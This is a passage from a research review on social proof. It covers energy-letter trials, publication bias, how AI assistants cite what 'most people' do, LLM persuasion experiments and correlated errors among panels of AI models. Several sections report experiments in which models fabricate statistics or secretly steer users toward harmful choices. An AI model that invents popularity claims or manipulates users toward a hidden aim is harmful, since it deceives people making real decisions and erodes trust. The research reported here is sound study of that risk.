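The effect depends partly on repetition. In an earlier trial in Minnesota, Allcott found that savings faded in the months between quarterly letters and grew again when the next one arrived. But J-PAL reports that households that stopped receiving letters after two years still used about 0.6 kWh a day less than the control group, while those that kept receiving them saved 50% to 60% more than that. The letters may have led people to form habits or buy more efficient appliances, which would last after the letters stopped.

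### What remains after correcting for publication bias

A reader who finds only the successful towel studies will overestimate how well such signs work. Publication bias causes this problem across whole fields because positive results are published more often than null ones, and it inflates reported effects most in small studies.

When half of people would do something anyway, a trial with 100 people per group can easily show a gap of several percentage points by chance. The gap is therefore statistically significant only if it is about 14 points or more. With 10,000 people per group, 1.4 points is enough. If journals print only significant successes, every published trial of the smaller size will show a gain of at least about 14 points, even if the message really adds one point or nothing.

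This filtering can show up in a plot of the trial results. Without it, small trials would scatter widely on both sides of the true effect and large ones would cluster near it, so the plot would be roughly symmetrical. If small trials with weak or negative results are missing, the plot is lopsided, and statisticians can estimate what the average would be with those trials included. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, a recent method, fits many models of how studies get published. Some of these models assume a real effect and others assume none. The method then averages them, giving more weight to those that better predict the published results.

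Correcting for publication bias can greatly change the conclusion. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges, which change how people see their options without banning any or altering prices much. Norm messages were one of many types. They found an average effect of d = 0.43. Maximilian Maier and colleagues applied the robust Bayesian method to the same data that year and got 0.04. If half of people would do something anyway, an effect of 0.43 raises that share by about 17 percentage points, and an effect of 0.04 raises it by less than two. Mertens and colleagues had also found signs of publication bias, so the two teams disagreed mainly about how large it was. Maier and colleagues acknowledged that effects varied so much between studies that some nudges might work well.

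The most direct evidence on norm messages comes from health. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) pooled 89 randomised studies from developed countries, with 85,759 participants. The messages initially showed a small but significant benefit, but the funnel plot was asymmetric, which can indicate publication bias. After a robust Bayesian correction for that bias, no effect remained, and there was moderate evidence that the average effect was zero. No type of message, health topic or audience clearly did better than the rest.

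Critics think this method corrects too much. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a blog post about statistics, argues that it pulls estimates towards zero twice. It starts by assuming that real effects are probably modest, then averages the result with models in which the effect is exactly zero. An estimate near zero therefore doesn't prove that the messages do nothing. This is a fair objection to the claim of no effect, but it doesn't make the uncorrected average reliable, because small studies are still missing from it. An average near zero could also combine messages that help with others that backfire. In a statement from the University of Innsbruck, Flecke advises practitioners to be cautious about norm messages but notes that some of the interventions succeeded.

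Effects on environmental behaviour look larger but are harder to interpret. *Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors* combines ten meta-analyses covering 430 studies and reports a d of 0.31 before any correction, but that figure covers six kinds of intervention, including norms. Messages that more and more people are giving up meat had a much smaller effect in web-based experiments by Weikertová and colleagues. According to *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, participants accepted that the trend existed, but their preference for vegetarian meals barely changed (d = 0.07).

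The electricity trials are the strongest evidence that social comparison can change behaviour outside a laboratory. They covered hundreds of thousands of households, so even a 2% reduction is far too large to be due to chance. The trials also suggest how large an effect to expect when ordinary people receive a message they didn't ask for.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

People rely more on others when they can't easily tell what is right. In the American experiments that Bond and Smith reviewed, conformity rose as the group's wrong answer became harder to distinguish from the right one. Experiments with rewards suggest that people conform in these cases because they want to be accurate. Robert Baron and colleagues asked 90 people to identify suspects and describe figures they had just seen, alongside two accomplices who gave wrong answers. A prize for accuracy cut conformity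 roughly in half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. In a later online experiment with 391 people, larger payments for correct trivia answers also made people choose the displayed majority answer more often.

Franzen and Mader call this evidence on money contradictory, but the distinction between normative and informational influence explains much of the contradiction. Under normative influence, people follow a group they can see is wrong to avoid standing out, and a reward for accuracy gives them a reason not to. But when people don't know the answer, they treat the group as evidence, which is informational influence, and the reward gives them a reason to use that evidence. People often ask assistants questions they can't answer themselves, so high stakes may not protect them from a false report of what others think.

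**Similarity.** In Bond and Smith's American studies, participants conformed less when they did not identify with the majority's group. A comparison with the wrong people can even have the opposite effect. In a 2018 retrospective, Schultz and colleagues describe a reanalysis of Opower data which found that some politically conservative households increased their electricity use after receiving the reports. These households already used more than their neighbours and neither donated to environmental groups nor paid for renewable energy. Schultz and colleagues think these households wanted to distance themselves from people who saved energy. The towel studies suggest that a narrower group does not always work better, though a friend's name is a much more personal signal than a room number.

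**Answering in private** doesn't reduce conformity as consistently as one might expect. Deutsch and Gerard's students made fewer errors when they answered behind partitions than when they answered face to face. Bond and Smith found no significant difference between experiments in which the majority learned a participant's answer and those in which it didn't, but only 14 of their 133 experiments kept the answer from the majority, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Towel reuse and electricity use are mostly private, so the effects on them suggest that social proof can work without an audience. In a private conversation with an assistant, an appeal to what others know has an advantage over a threat of their disapproval, unless the user expects them to learn what the user chose.

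**The effort or money an action takes** probably explains part of the gap between laboratory and field results, though none of these studies isolates it. Saying yes in a meeting takes a moment, while using less electricity means remembering to switch things off every day for months. The nearest thing to a direct test is the Bern experiment, where putting even one franc at stake on each answer reduced conformity.

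Franzen and Mader found no convincing link between conformity and intelligence, self-esteem or the need for approval. The only trait they linked to conformity was openness to experience, and people who scored high on it conformed less. These traits would therefore give an assistant little basis for identifying susceptible users, at least for line judgements.

### Small effects on many people

If letters cut electricity use by 2% in a million homes, they save the electricity that 20,000 homes use. No household would notice much difference on its bill, but a letter costs little to send. By 2018, Opower's reports had reached more than 60 million households, and Schultz and colleagues put the savings over a decade at 11 billion kWh.

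The same arithmetic applies to advice. Suppose an assistant tells ten million users that most people pick a certain insurance plan, and this raises the share who pick it by one percentage point. Almost all of them choose as they would have anyway, but 100,000 more people pick the plan. They might regret it if the remark is false or the plan is bad. The number could grow if the assistant then reports their choices to later users as further evidence that the plan is popular.

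Such an effect is hard to detect from outside. A trial needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a one-percentage-point change in something that half of people do anyway, and most of the experiments above had a few hundred in total. Asking users doesn't help much either. *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected* (Nolan, Schultz and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 810 Californians about saving energy. Their beliefs about what others did predicted their own behaviour better than any other belief in the survey, though they rated others' behaviour as the least important reason to save energy. The survey alone can't show that these beliefs caused the behaviour, since people who save energy may assume that others do too. But in a field experiment by the same team, a message about neighbours also changed behaviour more than messages giving other reasons to save energy.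 A company with ten million users can measure a one-point effect by showing the remark to half of them, but its users and an outside researcher with a few hundred volunteers would probably miss it.

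## What assistants say about other people, and whether it persuades

A one-point effect on ten million users matters only if assistants actually make remarks about other people. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in everyday conversations where nobody had asked the model to persuade anyone. Their opening example is a student who writes that depression is making it hard to finish assignments. The student doesn't ask about other people, but the assistant answers that more than 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode, and that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40% in a few years.

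### How often assistants mention other people

Poungpeth and colleagues took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums (on politics, marketing, mental health and plain explanations of complicated things) and condensed each into a one-sentence question. A language model played the user in 15 styles, from venting to arguing. Five models played the assistant: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3. Each combination ran twice, once with almost no instructions and once with an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled up to three persuasive techniques in each reply from a list of 40.

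Of 7,657 replies written without the instruction to persuade, 7,654 received at least one label. The labels include "logical appeal", which covers almost any reply that explains its reasoning, so the high count is less alarming than it may seem. One example the researchers gave the labelling model explains how nicotine patches reduce cravings. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of replies, and framing, the next most common, in 34.3%.

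Social proof was also on the list, but the text gives no separate rate for it. It was not among the six most common techniques, one of which, encouragement, appeared in 19.6% of replies. Social proof therefore appeared in at most a fifth of replies, and possibly far fewer.

Assistants may still mention other people more often than the social proof label suggests. In the student example, Poungpeth and colleagues label the 20 million adults as social proof but the 40% rise in demand for counselling as "evidence-based persuasion", although the rise also describes what other students do. Each reply could have at most three labels, so a passing remark about other people could go unlabelled. Rare techniques were also hard to recognise. Two human annotators agreed well when every label counted equally (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but only moderately when every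 technique counted equally (0.60), which gives rare techniques more weight. About four in ten of the labelling model's labels matched neither human's.

The examples labelled as social proof mostly offer comfort. In one, a smoker who has failed to quit reads that millions of people have been in the same position and that many of them eventually quit. It is useful for the smoker to know that quitting is possible, and unlike the remark about the insurance plan, this example doesn't recommend one product over another.

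People answering the same posts on Reddit referred to other people differently than the models did. Of 372 highly rated comments, 63.4% contained at least one technique. Testimony from non-experts was 7.8 percentage points more common than in the models' replies, and appeals to negative emotions were 10.3 points more common. Some commenters also appealed to what others approve of or made threats, which the models rarely or never did. Readers had voted these comments to the top, so they are better evidence of what forum readers reward than of how people usually talk.

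In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) found a related difference between human and model arguments. They had three older models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral) reply to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds and mark the comments that succeed. Nearly every model reply signalled trust in the poster, often with the phrase "I understand your perspective". The successful human comments seldom signalled trust, but they conveyed knowledge or similarity (a shared interest or outlook) more often than other human comments did. A model can't truthfully write "I used to think so too", as a person might, and can only report that other people did. This may not matter much, since crowdworkers judged the model's argument more likely than the successful human one to change the poster's mind in 83% of comparisons, though they were guessing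 how someone else would react.

When the models in the audit were instructed to be persuasive, logical appeals rose to 77.4% of replies, framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, and questions inviting the user to reflect fell from about 21% to 3.7%. The users in all these conversations were simulated, and the companies have since replaced most of the models. A label also shows only that a reply contains a technique, as Poungpeth and colleagues point out, and the technique might not have persuaded a real reader.

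### Where "most people" comes from

Suppose the woman choosing a health insurance plan reads that most people in her position find the high-deductible plan works well. That sentence could have originated in several ways, and she can't tell which from the wording.

The model may have picked up the claim from **training text**, such as forum posts, reviews and advice columns. The people who write these are not a random sample. Suppose 800 of a plan's 1,000 members are content and 200 are unhappy. If 5% of the content members and 20% of the unhappy ones each write a post, there will be 40 posts from each group. A model that summarized those posts faithfully would report an even split, even though 80% of members are content. The plan's terms may also have changed since the posts were written. And "most people find" is a stock phrase in advice writing, so a model can produce it without relying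 on any count of people.

An assistant with a search tool can instead **retrieve** a survey and report it, which makes the remark as reliable as the page it came from. Remarks with this origin are the easiest to check, because the assistant can say who ran the survey, when, and how many people answered.

A third possibility is **data about users or customers**. An employer's records could show what staff of her age with similar medical costs chose, which the assistant couldn't learn from general reading. Data about the assistant's own users is less reliable. If the assistant recommended the plan to them last year, their choices partly reflect its advice, and a million of those choices may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

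Finally, the model may have **invented** the claim. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) built a debating system from several copies of GPT-4o-mini, one of which was allowed to make up statistics. In a debate about social media, that copy cited a survey by a "Digital Safety Institute", in which 62% of users believed that content moderation leads to healthier discourse. Another copy wrote the message that the participant saw. That message attributed the finding to "a study" and left out the institute's name, the one detail that a sceptical reader could have looked up.

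An assistant can mislead users by saying "most people" even when its estimate is honest. Suppose a model's estimates of the percentage of people who do something are typically off by about 10 points (a standard deviation of 10). If 80% of people choose a plan, the model will almost never mistake them for a minority. If 55% do, it will name the wrong majority 31% of the time. A model with a reasonable average error can therefore still be unreliable when people are closely divided. Giving the percentage and its margin of error would show the user whether the majority is clear or in doubt.

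Users are unlikely to catch such mistakes by themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant that always argued for the right answer or one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

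People seldom find out whether an assistant's claims about other people are true. The woman may learn within a year whether the plan suited her, but she will probably never learn what her colleagues chose, so an assistant could regularly be wrong about them without losing her trust.

### Telling a model to use norms

The best evidence on whether such remarks persuade comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The positions came from a set of 707, balanced between left and right. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. A control group gave ratings without any persuasive conversation, and the persuasive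 effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

For each conversation, the researchers chose one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The norms prompt told it to demonstrate that other people agree with the position, especially people similar or important to the participant. This is an instruction to use social proof. The information prompt told the model to focus on facts and evidence.

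Conversations under the basic prompt, which gave the model no particular instructions, moved opinions by 8.34 percentage points, and those under the information prompt by 10.60. The norms prompt, which told the model to use social proof, was about as persuasive as the basic one. It did 0.04 points better, with a standard error of 0.23, so the true difference is probably between about −0.4 and +0.5 points.

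The table below compares each prompt with the basic one, first across all the experiments and then in the third alone, which used only GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The last column gives the average number of checkable factual claims the models made per conversation in that experiment.

| Prompt | Difference from basic, all experiments (pp) | Difference from basic, third experiment (pp) | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
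|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free choice among all strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Parliamentary debate style | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Appeal to the participant's moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing (drawing out the participant's views first) | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

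Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of this pattern to the number of claims the models made. Prompts that produced more claims generally persuaded more, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim. The norms prompt was the exception in the third experiment. With it, the models made almost three times as many claims as with the basic prompt, but persuaded people slightly less.

At 0.30 points per claim, the norms prompt's 7.6 extra claims should have added about 2.3 points, but the prompt instead lost 0.9, a shortfall of about 3.2 points. The debate prompt produced nearly the same number of claims and left opinions 2.1 points further in the intended direction than the norms prompt did, a gap more than four times its standard error. In the earlier experiments, the norms prompt fell short by much less, if at all. It produced between 1.7 and 2.7 extra claims, which predicts gains of 0.5 to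 0.8 points. The measured gains were 0.2 to 0.5 points, all within the prediction's margin of error.

With the newest models, claims in the norms conversations were thus less persuasive than the same number of claims in a debate. One possible reason is that many of the positions lacked majority support. A model told to show that others agree with an unpopular position has to either cite a subgroup that agrees or exaggerate the support. Participants may also have thought that a policy's popularity has little to do with whether it is right. The published averages cannot show whether either explanation is correct, because they combine claims about other people with all other claims.

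Personalisation made little difference either. In some conversations the model knew the participant's initial rating and the reasons they gave for it. In others, the researchers also used details such as age, education and party to train the model or select its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than a point. That average covers all eight prompts, so the benefit could still be larger for norms, where such details would help a model choose which "people like you" to mention.

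The information prompt also reduced accuracy. A search-enabled model checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, this share fell from 78% under the other prompts to 62% under the information prompt. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop. These ratings cover claims of every kind, so the accuracy of claims about public opinion could be higher or lower.

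### Invented figures and hidden aims

Falsehood and persuasiveness rose together in those conversations, so the false claims may have been what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. The stronger evidence is that conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy probably arises because a model that has to supply twenty facts in nine minutes runs out of good ones.

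Fabrication looked more effective in the debates run by Timm and colleagues. Each of their 33 participants read two short arguments, one by a person and one by GPT-4o-mini, and had four written debates with GPT-4o-mini, all in random order. The model used no special strategy in one debate, statistics that it could invent in another, arguments tailored to the participant's personality and background in a third, and both tailoring and statistics in the fourth. The debates that combined the two shifted opinions in the intended direction 51% of the time, compared with 32% for the argument written by a person.

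With 33 participants, that difference is about six people. One condition was a debate and the other a page of text, and only the debate used tailoring and invented figures. So the result shows that a cheap model allowed to lie can be persuasive, but not how much the lies contributed.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing tactics in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a critical boss, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to one of three assistants, and rated them again. The first assistant tried to help, the second secretly tried to steer the person towards a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden aim and a list of established psychological strategies for achieving it.

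Giving the assistant a hidden aim made people much more likely to switch to a harmful option, but adding the list of strategies made almost no further difference. In the financial problems, people switched in 28.3% of cases with the helpful assistant, 61.4% with the hidden aim alone and 59.6% with both the hidden aim and the strategies. (The abstract gives 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the hidden aim alone.) In the emotional problems, the shares were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%.

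The list may have made people more suspicious of the assistant. In the financial problems, 28.9% of people who talked to the assistant with the strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those who talked to the assistant without them. That is 11 people against 5, in groups of about 38, so the difference could be chance. The groups are also too small to rule out that the strategies raised or lowered the rate of harmful switches by ten percentage points.

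Sabour and colleagues do not name social proof among the strategies in their breakdown of the assistant's replies. The assistant mostly flattered people, made them feel good or diverted their attention, and used invented information in fewer than 4% of its replies. The assistant that was not given a list of tactics could also use any tactic, including remarks about other people. The experiment therefore shows that a capable model with a harmful goal needs no instruction in psychology to manipulate people, but it does not show how well any single tactic works.

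### From opinions to choices

Most of these experiments measured ratings or hypothetical decisions, and what people do with their own money may be harder to change. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested a real decision. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of a win they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers told everyone, truthfully, whom they would be talking to and that the decision was real. Neither kind of conversation changed how much people gave. Each group had about 150 people, so the experiment could have detected a large shift in donations but not a small one.

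Simple cues from a chatbot can change hypothetical choices. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) found that presenting one college as the status quo raised the share of people who chose it from 53% to 70%. The same kind of cue had no detectable effect on a choice between investments. A status quo is not a majority, but neither cue gives information about the option's quality. The result suggests that a chatbot can sometimes sway people considerably without giving them many facts, at least when they have no stake in the answer.

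### A weak tool, or one fact among many

The results for the norms prompt allow two readings. One is that social proof persuades less well than facts about the issue when an AI system uses it, because a chatbot can only report what other people think, and a report exerts little of the pressure to fit in that a group in the room does. The five accomplices in Bern, who moved people's stated political opinions by tens of points, were in the room waiting for an answer.

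Comparisons with human persuaders give this reading some indirect support. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people (an effect size of 0.02). If people generally use more social pressure and testimony than models do, as they did on Reddit, it gave them no visible advantage. However, the individual studies varied widely and tested models older than today's.

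On the other reading, a claim about what people do persuades like any other fact. The 40% rise in demand for counselling, for example, fits either label. If so, the norms prompt failed to stand out because the model it was compared with could already mention other people whenever that helped. Conversations under the norms prompt moved opinions by about 8.4 points in total, and some of that may have come from claims about other people. The prompt's small gains in the first experiments were also roughly the size expected from the extra claims.

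The third experiment is the main evidence against this second reading, since a dozen claims under the norms prompt persuaded people less than a dozen under the debate prompt. It supports a more limited version, in which claims about other people persuade as facts do, when they are relevant to the question. Nurses' support for a political position is weak evidence that it is right, but the experience of similar people may be the best evidence a user can get about a restaurant or an insurance plan. The experiments with norms covered only politics, where most participants had opinions already, so they are a poor guide to how much an assistant could sway a user with such a claim about a product the user knows nothing about.

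None of these experiments changed only one sentence about other people in an otherwise identical conversation. Doing so would separate the two readings if that sentence were compared with other evidence of equal strength, which is possible in a quiz with known answers. A chatbot could tell one group that an earlier participant chose answer A, and that people in that participant's pool get such questions right 70% of the time. It could tell another group that a measuring instrument with the same 70% accuracy points to A. Both reports multiply the odds on A by 2.33, so a person who treats social proof as plain evidence should respond equally to both. Social proof is less persuasive than the other evidence if the report about a person moves people less, but if it moves them more, they are responding to something besides the evidence.

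Two further variations would help show why other people's answers persuade participants. The researchers could report three people's answers instead of one, and tell some participants that two of the three had copied the third. Someone who weighs evidence should discount the copies, while someone who simply likes company might not. The researchers could also tell half of the participants that others will see their answer, which should matter only if people follow the crowd to fit in.

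Such an experiment would need roughly 3,700 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale, judging by the spread of ratings in Hackenburg and colleagues' work. Paying participants for correct answers would make their responses choices and not just opinions. That would bring the test closer to what a user does when an assistant tells her which plan most people pick.

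## When the crowd is made of AI agents

Some products now send a user's question to several AI systems and show the answers side by side. The systems can then form a majority themselves, whereas a single assistant can only report what most people chose. If three systems all recommend the same insurance plan, the user faces a unanimous group, even if they know that all its members are AI systems.

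Researchers first tested whether people conform to machines by using groups of robots. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) describes a 2014 version of Asch's experiment in which people did not significantly conform to robots, and a later one in which children conformed but adults mostly resisted. Another team found that people did conform to a group of robots, so the outcome seems to depend on the task and setting.

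### Panels of one, three and five

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested panels of AI advisers on 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant made 50 predictions of one of three kinds: whether an American in 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. They answered, read the advice, and answered again. Of the participants, 260 got advice from one, three or five advisers. The other 88 had three advisers with faces, names and a chatty tone. These features made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice or were right.

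The advisers were much simpler than current AI assistants. Each was a decision tree, a small model that makes a prediction by checking facts such as age and occupation one at a time. The researchers chose trees that each got 35 of the 50 cases right (70%), and had GPT-4o turn the facts that mattered most to each prediction into a short written explanation. Participants were right about 64% of the time before seeing any advice.

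In the income task, people with three advisers ended up right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one. Three advisers also did better than one in the dating task, with medians of 68% and 64%, but panel size made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending.

The advisers' level of agreement mattered more than their number. The table shows how often people who initially disagreed with the panel's majority switched to its answer.

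| Panel's vote | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

People gave up correct answers more often when the panel was unanimously wrong. In the income task with three advisers, people who started with the right answer kept it in 60% of cases when two advisers disagreed with them, but in only 21% when all three did.

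Some of this deference was sensible, because the researchers did not decide when the advisers would agree, and unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones. But in the income task, deferring did people little good when they had disagreed with all three advisers. They ended up right in 57% of these cases, and the published averages imply that the panel was right in only about half. If the advisers' errors had been independent of one another and of the participant's, the panel would have been right in about 88%. The panel probably did worse than that because all the trees had learned from the same 500 cases, so they tended to misjudge the same people.

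### Outnumbered by agents

A question about income has a right answer, which gives people a reason to treat agreement as evidence. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, chose two questions on which people hold opinions: whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads, and whether violent video games make young people violent. The 93 people in the analysis knew they would be talking to one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. Every group read the same scripted arguments, so the extra agents added no new arguments.

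People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five disagreeing agents did not move people significantly more than one did. When the agents agreed with people, five agents left them with more extreme opinions than three did, but not significantly more extreme than one did.

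Song and colleagues suggest that some people resisted when five agents opposed them because they felt their freedom to decide was threatened. The experiment did not test this explanation, and with about 30 people in each group, the difference between three agents and five may be due to chance.

Sasaki and Inaba instead added an agent to the participant's side of the conversation. A persuader built on GPT-4.1 encouraged 480 people in Japan to eat more regular or balanced meals. A quarter of them talked to the persuader alone. The rest were joined by a second agent, Yuu, whom the persuader was also trying to convince. Yuu expressed doubts for two turns, then either agreed with the persuader or remained doubtful. Some participants had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

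Despite the paper's title, watching Yuu be persuaded did not change people's attitudes significantly more than the persuader did alone. The reported differences, on a five-point scale, put people who had chatted with Yuu first about 0.27 points ahead of those who had only the persuader, and people who watched Yuu without chatting first about 0.16 points behind them. Participants became more receptive when Yuu gave in, but part of that increase was a recovery, because Yuu's earlier doubts had made them less receptive than people who faced the persuader alone.

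### Evidence or pressure

Song and colleagues think that groups of agents exert only normative influence. Their participants felt more pressure to agree with five agents than with one, with average ratings of 3.8 versus 3.1 on one topic and 3.7 versus 2.9 on the other, on a seven-point scale. One compared the agents to a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Ratings of informational influence did not differ significantly. Song and colleagues suggest that people see several agents as one system repeating itself, so the extra agents can make disagreement uncomfortable without adding evidence.

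The experiment supports the first half of that account better than the second. But a host agent pointed out by name that the others agreed with each other, which may have created much of the discomfort. Participants in the five-agent group were also nearly seven years younger on average than those in the one-agent group, and the younger participants in the five-agent group reported more pressure. If age had the same effect across groups, it would explain about a third of the difference between them on the first topic. The survey tested for informational influence partly with the statement "My decision was influenced by the opinion of the agent(s)", which does not measure whether the agents' agreement made the opinion seem more likely to be true.

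Tsuchiya and Baba present their results as a counterexample, in which people did treat agreement among AI advisers as a sign of correctness. One participant said, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Participants reported little pressure, with averages between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and it did not rise significantly with the number of advisers. A few still said they had felt obliged to go along.

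It is harder to show that these participants were conforming rather than sensibly counting votes. Their accuracy was no higher with five advisers than with three, and Tsuchiya and Baba argue that it should have been if people had simply been counting votes. But the same thing would happen if the advisers tended to make the same errors, because the extra two would add little information.

The two experiments are compatible if the kind of influence depends on the question. When three advisers agree about someone's income, their agreement may well be evidence that they are right. But three agents who repeat the same arguments about self-driving cars give no more reason to agree than one agent would, so any extra effect is more likely to come from social pressure.

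Comparing what people say in front of others with what they write privately is a better test than asking how they felt. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, a study of 165 people answering moral dilemmas. Some participants joined a video call with six accomplices who all gave the same objectionable answers. Others heard such answers from what they believed was an AI system, but was really a researcher playing recordings in a robotic voice. Among participants facing the six people, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with fewer than 3% among those who heard the supposed AI.

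When the AI gave reasons for its answers, it influenced people about as much as the six accomplices did, and more than when it gave answers alone. This suggests that people who followed the AI had accepted its reasoning, while many of those who followed the group conformed without believing its answers. The experiment used only one AI, however, so it can't show whether six AIs would make people say things they don't believe.

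A study of larger groups gives a hint that they might. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds, in randomly matched pairs. Each group included between 0 and 18 AI agents, and nobody knew which partners were agents. Once a third of a group were agents, people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards theirs. In groups with 18 agents, people converged strongly on a shared description but agreed with it less than people in groups with three agents did.

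That looks like compliance without acceptance, but the task encouraged it. After each round, players saw a score for how closely their description matched their partner's, so they may have adopted the common wording partly to score well. People were also less willing to copy partners they took for AI, except in the groups with 18 agents, where this reluctance seemed to disappear. Each of those groups had only six people, so this last finding is tentative.

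### Why agreeing models are weak evidence

Chen and colleagues' agents all ran on the same model, so they described the shape in similar terms from the first round, before they had influenced one another. A person who met several of them could easily mistake one model's tendencies for a group's opinion.

The same problem affects factual questions. A model repeats some of its errors every time it answers, so agreement among a hundred copies shows only that the model is consistent, and it may be consistently wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of AI answers to medical questions, found that when eight answers all agreed, they were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three standard tests and 79% of the time on a harder one.

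Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

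Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which the formula for the effective number of independent voices makes equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed.

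Newer and better models can amount to even fewer independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two replies was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges made from five small open models were far less accurate but counted as 3.5. Some of the stronger models' shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make good models appear to be wrong together.

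People's errors are also correlated, but apparently less than AI models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the same formula, three forecasters are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones at a correlation of 0.77, and 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2.

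Suppose the woman choosing between two insurance plans consults three assistants, each of which picks the better plan 70% of the time, and all three recommend the same one. If their errors were independent, she could be 93% confident that it is the better plan. If their errors are as correlated as those of the three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study, she should be about 77% confident, not much more than the 70% that one assistant's recommendation would justify.

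Agreement among AI agents is stronger evidence that they are right when there are many possible wrong answers. If there are only two insurance plans to choose from, any two assistants that choose the wrong one must agree. On competition mathematics, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that wrong answers varied so much that a panel of models almost never agreed on the same one. On graduate-level science questions, the whole panel agreed on the same wrong answer 3% of the time. Models can still all fail on the same mathematics problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in a test got the same problem wrong 5.2% of the time, more than twice as often as the correlations between pairs predicted, though they may not have given the same wrong answer.

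### What one dissenting agent does

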